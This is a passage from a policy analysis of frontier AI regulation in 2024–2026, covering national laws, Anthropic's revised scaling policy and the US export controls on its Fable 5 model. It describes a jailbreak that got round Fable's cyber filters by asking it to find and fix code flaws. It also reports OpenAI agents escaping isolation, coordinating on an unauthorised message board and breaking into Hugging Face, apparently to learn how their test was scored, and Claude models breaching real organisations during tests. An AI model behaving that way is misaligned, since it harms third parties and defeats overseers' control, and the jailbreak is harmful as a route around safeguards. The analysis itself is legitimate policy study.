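South Korea is the clearest case of a national government that legislated during the eighteen months. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, eight weeks after Anthropic's October post, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the timing is not evidence that Anthropic influenced them.

Most of the act promotes the AI industry or regulates particular uses, such as AI in hospitals and in hiring. Article 32 requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold by decree at 10²⁶ operations and added conditions about how advanced a system is and how much it could affect people's lives and rights. If Epoch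 AI's estimates are right, hardly any models were large enough to reach the threshold.

The act does not require developers to publish their frameworks or hire outside evaluators. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is 0.001% of annual revenue for a company with $2 billion in revenue. A developer that violates Article 32 faces the fine only if it then disobeys a ministry order to correct the violation. The ministry also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt.

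The ministry could still use the information it receives, and a company may have reasons other than the fine to obey a government order. But the law is a weak response to severe risks, because a developer would spend far more on a serious set of biological tests than it could be fined for skipping them.

### Japan

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use. The act sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no penalties and no duties specific to frontier models. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance and advice.

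The government chose this approach because it was worried that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and thought existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright, together with voluntary guidelines, could deal with most harms. This is close to Casado's position. Its weakness is that existing law punishes a person who uses an AI model to attack a hospital's network, but doesn't require the developer to check beforehand whether its model makes such attacks easy.

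### China

China controlled the release of chatbots more tightly than any Western country, but for different reasons. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that can influence opinion. In practice, this lets regulators block a chatbot's public release. The measures ban content that threatens state power or national security, promotes terrorism, discriminates or spreads false information. They do not apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

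The rules touch on misuse, since a provider might fail the assessment if its chatbot explains how to make a weapon. But they don't require providers to measure uplift, test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or plan for loss of control. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commit the state to monitor AI risks more closely but don't give developers detailed duties.

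The document closest to Anthropic's concerns is Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee and other bodies published in September 2025. It discusses the misuse of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the possibility that people lose control of AI, but it is only a recommendation. China could probably turn such advice into requirements faster than most countries, because its regulators already approve services before launch and could add tests for dangerous abilities to that process. By 30 April 2026, they had not published a binding rule requiring such tests.

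### The United Kingdom

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. That November, within days of Anthropic's post, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within a year. He wanted to make companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. When the eighteen months ended, the government had not introduced a bill. Ministers had grown more reluctant to act before the Trump administration did, and a long dispute over AI and copyright had made legislating harder.

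Governments had good reason to make AI companies' safety promises binding. In May 2024, at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough. CSIS cites a tracker that later graded companies on keeping these promises. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

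Britain instead relied on the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but has no statutory powers. It depends on developers for access and cannot stop a release, even if its test results are alarming. The EU was due to gain strong powers but had too few specialists to use them. Those who drafted the EU's safety chapter held up the British institute as a model for recruitment. The institute paid technical staff far more than the usual government salary, hired them quickly, and sent people to California to recruit.

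## How did Anthropic's own policy and lobbying change after the warning?

For most of the time between October 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic asked governments for less than it had in its warning, but by the end of that period it was asking for much more. It had also rewritten the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it once offered lawmakers as a prototype, and dropped the policy's best-known promise.

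### Lobbying for transparency

Although Anthropic warned in October 2024 that transparency alone "does not guarantee robust policies", it lobbied mostly for transparency in 2025. In June Amodei wrote an article opposing the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and in July the company proposed a federal transparency standard. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, and in September it endorsed California's SB 53, from which a yearly audit requirement had been removed. The *Policy* page on Anthropic's website also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the measures the company has advocated, and mentions lobbying for well-funded teams at NIST.

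Two of these measures, the EU Code and the Illinois bill, go further than transparency by calling for outside evaluators, though the Code allows some exceptions. Anthropic was thus willing to support stronger duties that others had drafted. Its position on New York's RAISE Act is harder to judge. Amodei later wrote that the company helped to pass it, but he didn't say whether Anthropic had backed the bill's original ban on releasing dangerous models or only the final version, which copied most of California's law.

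### What version 3.0 changed

In the October post, Anthropic called responsible scaling policies "a workable policy" that companies could follow and still compete. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined the company full-time in January 2025 and in February began pushing to replace Anthropic's policy with a new version. The result, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026.

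Anthropic had described the old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. This promise was never quite unconditional, although many people took it that way. If a competitor reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency.

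Under version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for models that could greatly speed up AI research, which the policy defines as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to

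- run ambitious research projects on security;
- log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble;
- test Claude's behaviour systematically;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards;
- publish the results, with a review by at least one outside expert.

This is a serious programme of work, but Anthropic could complete all of it and still be unable to show that the model was safe.

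Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has good safeguards, which Anthropic must then match. Neither situation applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

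The company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic reports whether it has met them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. Outside review is required only if a report covers one of the very capable models described above and the public version leaves out important information.

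The policy no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its risks, and it still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, though none of the thresholds in that version required this. The company chose to be stricter than its written policy, but its judgement could just as easily be laxer in another case.

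### Slow governments, or a badly designed policy?

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to slow government action. It wrote that safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" and blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Transformer that Anthropic had hoped the original policy might lead to legislation or an international treaty, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet" (*The end of voluntary pauses*). When Anthropic loosened its policy, citing government inaction, nine weeks remained of the eighteen months it had given governments to act.

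Anthropic also gave two reasons that had less to do with politics. The first was that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Longer studies did not settle the question, partly because better models were available by the time the studies ended. The second reason was that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

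Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. He thought the worst flaw was that the policy put pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop development for years, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

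Karnofsky's dates support his account. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, when more than fourteen of the eighteen months remained, so governments' failure to act in that period can't have started the revision. Their inaction may still have made it easier to justify. Kaplan also cited competition, saying in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that week, but a source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated.

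### Was it a broken promise?

In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepted Anthropic's logic on its own terms but objected to its repeated claim that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. He thought "will not" was more accurate. He was right about pausing, which a company can always do if it accepts the consequences. "Cannot" is fairer for the security standard that RAND considered out of reach, though Anthropic could have paused in response to that problem too.

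Other critics were angrier about how Anthropic had presented the old policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 critique, quotes an old online exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that the policy bound the company to its commitments. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should be held accountable because the promise had won it goodwill.

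Karnofsky conceded part of this. He admitted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but pointed out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He also argued that it would do little good if Anthropic paused alone, because rivals close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, and because the evidence was so ambiguous that Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist".

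Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, gave the change a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked it at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new reports and goals, and because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also thought that if Anthropic really believed this was a collective action problem, its own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation.

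That last criticism is hard to answer. Anthropic treated the political climate as something it had to adapt to, but as one of the largest AI developers it also had some influence on that climate. Abandoning the promise to pause is easier to defend if the company then campaigns for a law that would bind its competitors as well, but in February 2026 Anthropic was campaigning mostly for laws that would not require any developer to pause.

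### What this means for laws built on company frameworks

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but Anthropic's revision of its RSP shows how little that can achieve. California can penalise a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for withdrawing the commitment first. If the old RSP had been Anthropic's official framework in California, the company could still have replaced it, provided that it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both immediately.

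Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from the RSP. It wrote in version 3.0 of the RSP that it would use other documents wherever the law goes beyond the RSP or differs from it. California's attorney general could therefore probably enforce only the compliance framework, while the more ambitious promises in the RSP remain voluntary. Anthropic also revises the RSP often, and lists further versions that took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. Some of the changes may be minor, but a regulator would have to read each version to find out.

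Making the frameworks permanent by law would be a poor solution, because companies make mistakes in them. Karnofsky worried that the old policy had led Anthropic to focus on a few prominent measures against the theft of model weights and neglect many small improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Such a law would have forced the company to keep those priorities. Developers are also likely to promise less if they can't take a promise back.

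A better approach is to let companies change their frameworks but set a minimum standard that they don't control. The EU Code does some of this, since a signatory has to use state-of-the-art tests and justify each release to the AI Office whatever its latest framework says. Legislators could also require a notice period before a weaker framework takes effect, to give regulators time to object. If serious consequences depend on whether a model is dangerous, someone other than the developer should assess it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is good evidence for this, because he wanted the policy to work.

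### The June 2026 proposal

In June, six weeks or so after the eighteen months ended, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers, and suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for the regulator. His proposal has five elements:

1. A qualified third party tests each model above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse.
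2. The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks in those areas. The law must include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
3. The evaluators are either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
4. Developers protect their model weights, test their own security regularly and work with the government against major attackers.
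5. Developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

According to Anthropic's summary of the legislative framework published with Amodei's essay, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, whose developers earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Under the framework, governments would also prepare society for attacks that aren't stopped, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure.

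| | October 2024 post | SB 53, endorsed in 2025 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | safety frameworks and risk evaluations | frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | the same, plus regular risk reports |
| Outside checks | "some mechanism", unspecified | none required | at least one independent evaluator |
| Incentives | several options, none chosen | fines of up to $1 million | fines tied to worldwide revenue |
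| Power to block a release | none | none | yes, for catastrophic risks |
| Federal override of state law | possible | not applicable | only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

Amodei's essay calls for third-party testing, but in the summary the developer tests the model and an independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. A reviewer can spot bad reasoning but may miss a dangerous ability that the developer never looked for. The phrase "block or deter" is also open to interpretation. The summary says that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, so the first version of such a law might rely on fines and leave the release decision to the company.

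Ambiguous tests would also be a problem under the proposal. A regulator with the power to block releases would often have evidence as inconclusive as Anthropic's own on biology, so many cases would depend on who has the burden of proof. The regulator might block every frontier model if developers had to prove that their models were safe, and might never block one if the government had to prove that it was dangerous. Anthropic's February recommendations for the industry put the burden on developers, but the June proposal seems to put more of it on the government, which would have to find the risk unacceptable.

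The proposal is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic only wants rules it already follows. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to get an outside review only in rare cases, but the June framework would require every covered developer to engage an independent evaluator. The framework would also give the power to stop Anthropic's products to a government that had recently been in open conflict with the company. However, a rich company can bear such rules more easily than a poor one, and Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause before it had to make any sacrifice to keep it.

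Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for this proposal and a separate one on job losses.

### Does Amodei's explanation fit the urgency of 2024?

Amodei's main reason for not asking for all this earlier was that nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good detailed laws. He said the company's experience with the RSP showed that a fixed list of requirements could easily lead to things that matter little "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts". The figure seems to be illustrative, but Karnofsky's account of the security work describes a similar problem.

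The explanation fits Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom, in which the company wanted to begin with adaptable rules and consider prescriptive ones in perhaps two to three years. Amodei's proposal came 22 months later, just short of two years. Anthropic could also consistently urge quick action in 2024 while being unsure about the details, because a government can quickly pass a simple law that makes companies disclose what they know.

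But his account leaves out much of what Anthropic asked for in October 2024. The company wanted transparency, verification and incentives, and legislators don't need to predict which risks will matter to require verification or create incentives. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, whatever it covers. A law can hold a company accountable for being much less careful than its competitors, as the October post suggested. Uncertainty about the risks is a good reason to avoid a detailed list of tests, but it doesn't justify dropping the demand that someone check the company's claims.

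Amodei's other explanation, that transparency had "felt like all that was possible", accounts for this better. California had dropped the audit from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. But the two explanations are hard to reconcile. If transparency was the right policy for 2025, Anthropic had little reason to regret not getting more. If it was a compromise, the company had publicly settled for a rule close to the one it had criticised in 2024.

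The plan to learn from transparency before regulating further also worked out differently from how Amodei described it. His main reason for concluding that the risks had arrived was Mythos, a model his own company had built, tested and chosen to restrict. California's law had been in force for barely three months by then, and Anthropic had been publishing system cards for years without being required to.

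The compromise probably also delayed outside testing, which needs qualified evaluators, agreed standards and access to the models. A shortage of auditors was one reason California's proposed audits would not have started until 2030. In June 2026 Anthropic was still asking governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and fund them. That work could have started in 2024, before anyone knew which dangers would come first.

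## Did delay lead to hasty regulation after April 2026?

One government measure after April 2026 clearly fits Anthropic's warning about "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its two newest models, and the company withdrew the models from nearly everyone for up to nineteen days. Most other government action between May and early October was slow, voluntary or both.

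| Measure | Date in 2026 | Binding on developers? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May | no | extended an existing programme |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | no | eight weeks after Mythos Preview, with at least one rejected draft |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | yes | about a day of talks, though some officials had considered controls for weeks |
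| Illinois SB 315 | July | yes | ordinary legislation, with audits from 2028 |
| EU enforcement powers | 2 August | yes | the EU set the date in 2024 |
| White House accord | 29 September | no | eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |

### The voluntary order of 2 June

Officials in the Trump administration argued at length over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept off general sale because of its hacking ability. Dean Ball recalls some of the argument in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. David Sacks suggested that Anthropic had raised too many false alarms about safety. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, thought the real problem was AI hacking in general, since other developers would soon have similar models. A few weeks later, Sacks praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available. He considered it about as capable as Mythos.

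The argument ended in a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process that works roughly like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
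2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Elsewhere in the order, he told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws.

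The order does not look hasty. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the texts, the rejected May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The order's 30 days looks like the result of ordinary bargaining. The threshold also depends on a model's capabilities rather than the computing power behind it, so a small model that hacks well could be covered. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

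The measure's weaknesses come from caution. Developers can decline to take part, whereas Biden's order required companies to report to the government. The threshold is secret, and the tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never be covered.

Ball, however, thought from the start that the order created "a de facto licensing regime", because a company would be unwise to release a powerful model without the government's approval. Events ten days later suggested he was right.

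### How Anthropic lost Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strict filters against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a very simple way round Fable's filters (a "jailbreak"). Fable would refuse to hack a server, but if a user gave it a program's code and asked it to find and fix the flaws, it would. An attacker could then work backwards from the repairs to the flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

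Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House on Thursday. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relays reporting by Politico and others, describes about 24 hours of talks in which officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, tried to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Amodei told them the problem was limited and specific. The officials then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes.

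Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, and this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users.

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company said that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It disputed three things:

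- **The seriousness of the jailbreak.** It was narrow, and nobody had found a "universal" one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.
- **The added danger.** Other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.
- **The standard.** No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later reported tests in support of the second point. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable barely hindered an attacker who wanted to repeat Amazon's experiment.

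On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises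 or circumstances changed. Anthropic was therefore operating under something like a conditional licence, although no law set the conditions.

### Was using a chatbot an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. The government had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

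Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce did not identify the military-intelligence use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

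It is harder to say whether anyone had exported anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users send questions over the internet and receive only answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

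Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the rules already cover a similar case. People can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make sharing access to a chatbot one.

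Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Fable's filters could not block them, which was the point in dispute. He found the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

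Congress and the administration had both left this gap open. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access by foreigners, a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration withdrew in 2025, would have created an export category for model weights, but even that would not have applied to ordinary users.

### The government's case

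The strongest argument for the directive is that Fable was Mythos behind a set of filters. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes a post by Sacks saying that if the filters fail, "you've exposed Mythos and its advanced cyber capabilities" to people who should not have them. Anthropic had spent two months warning publicly that those capabilities were dangerous. When a major technology company that is also an Anthropic investor warns that the filters have failed, an official can reasonably want the model offline while experts assess how serious the failure is.

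Sacks also wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed White House official called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Lawrence that the company's conduct had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

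Some of the distrust predated the jailbreak. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post report based partly on two unnamed White House officials, describes a dispute from several weeks earlier. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get early access to Mythos, but the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. According to the two officials, Anthropic took days to name them, and one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended that company's access. Officials at the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA then wanted export controls, but others in the administration thought that was too drastic.

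A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this, saying that the company had not withheld the name and that the government first threatened controls on 12 June. Both accounts come from anonymous people with an interest in the outcome. If the officials are right, they had a security reason to worry about who could use the less restricted model, regardless of how serious Amazon's finding was.

An official also complained that Anthropic had not complied with the voluntary testing scheme in the June order. This complaint is weaker, because the scheme was voluntary and didn't exist yet when Fable came out. The agencies still had seven weeks to design it. Anthropic also says it worked with the government, the British institute and others on thousands of hours of tests before the launch.

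A temporary pause to investigate was defensible, but the directive was a clumsy way to get one. It affected foreign nationals at Anthropic, including researchers who might have helped to fix the problem. Although the letter did not name American customers, the directive shut them out too, including security staff who used the models for defence. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, likened the treatment of Fable to "the death penalty" for a speeding offence.

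### Three critics

Ball blamed both sides. He compared the dispute to a country with no drug regulator, where a company releases a powerful drug without going through the government's voluntary safety scheme. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely because it no longer trusts the company. He thought Anthropic had read the official policy too literally, and that it was naive to release such a model without explicit approval while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and supporting Democratic candidates.

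Ball's main criticism was that the decision had been made by White House officials who had little technical background and a low opinion of the company. They had hurriedly answered technical questions about how serious a jailbreak is, what attacks it allows and how it compares with others. Ball contrasted this with the actual Food and Drug Administration, which has to give written reasons for rejecting a drug and whose decisions companies can appeal. He wanted Congress to pass a technical law restraining both industry and government, with independent private bodies doing much of the assessment, rather than create a copy of that agency for AI. In 2024 he had opposed SB 1047 because the dangers were not yet known facts.

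Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, thought the demand made no sense. In *AI #173* he argued that a model that is good at writing secure code must also be good at finding insecure code, so a filter can't separate the two, and Anthropic could satisfy the government only by removing much of Fable's ability to program. The outcome was milder than he feared, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique and kept Fable useful. But he was right that the fix would make Fable less useful, because the new filter stopped more legitimate work. According to Anthropic's evidence, users of much weaker models could still create the danger that the filter removed.

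The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". EFF objected that models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme, and suspected that the administration was again trying to punish Anthropic. It also thought restrictions on AI models raised the same free-speech concerns as the export controls on encryption software it had fought in the 1990s, when it helped to establish that computer code is a form of speech. EFF's suggestion that Mythos might be only a modest improvement is harder to accept after the British tests in April, though its comparison with other models is fair for the particular flaws in Amazon's report.

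Nobody had an agreed way to settle how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

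The first criterion is essentially Casado's test of marginal risk. The Amazon technique would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. It would score high on the third if, as Mowshowitz reports, a plain request to fix code was enough, and high on the fourth once the press had described it. Anthropic's outline has no rule for combining the scores, so officials and the company could still have disagreed, but they would have known what they disagreed about.

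### Legislation at its usual speed

State legislators and the EU, meanwhile, went on much as before. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, requiring annual independent audits starting in 2028. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York left one out of its final law. The wait until 2028 gives auditors time to train and agree on standards. But if a developer ignores its own framework in 2026 or 2027, the Illinois audits will come too late to matter for any model released in those years.

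Other proposals dealt with whistleblowing and with who is qualified to check developers. Connecticut's provisions cover whistleblowers, whom New York's act does not protect. In California, AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors, and SB 813, as first proposed, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which is close to what Ball wants. These proposals are fairly technical and address known gaps, and none looks like a panicked response to Mythos or Fable.

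The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, the date legislators had set two years earlier. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. If anything, European legislators were responding to complaints that they had regulated too early.

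### Real break-ins, and a voluntary accord

Events much more alarming than Amazon's jailbreak followed that summer. During a test of their hacking ability in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

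On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations. The breaches were much closer to the accidental or autonomous damage that Anthropic had briefly mentioned in 2024 than anything known in April was.

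The Hugging Face attack was followed by an accord with no legal force, rather than the bad law we would expect if governments regulate badly after a shock. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

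Outside auditors would be a real improvement if the companies hire good ones and let them see enough, but a company that doesn't faces no penalty. The accord repeats the pattern of the voluntary promises companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, except that by September 2026 OpenAI was itself calling for compulsory national rules. As of 7 October 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models or one overriding state AI laws.

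### Was delay the cause?

The administration reacted far more harshly to a narrow jailbreak in June than to an actual break-in in July. This difference is easier to explain by the government's relationship with Anthropic than by the size of the shocks. The Pentagon had already tried to exclude the company from federal work, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right. The Washington Post's sources said the administration did not intend to act against other companies' models.

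This comparison isn't perfect. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and an export ban on a public product would have been an odd remedy for that. Officials were also not worried only about Anthropic, since in June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". And if the government had merely wanted to punish Anthropic, it probably would not have lifted the controls within three weeks.

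The quarrel explains much of why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. It also means the June directive was less sudden than it looked, if officials really had been considering export controls for weeks. But the drafting shows little sign of that preparation, since Commerce used a rule about particular countries to impose a worldwide ban.

Only certain kinds of earlier legislation might have prevented the episode. A national transparency law like the one Anthropic proposed in October 2024 would have made almost no difference. California's transparency law had already been in force for five months, and nobody was complaining that Anthropic had hidden its safeguards. A law requiring tests, such as the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, would have given officials better evidence about Fable. But CAISI could already test the model, and its researchers later found both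 the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Officials acted before any such assessment had settled the question.

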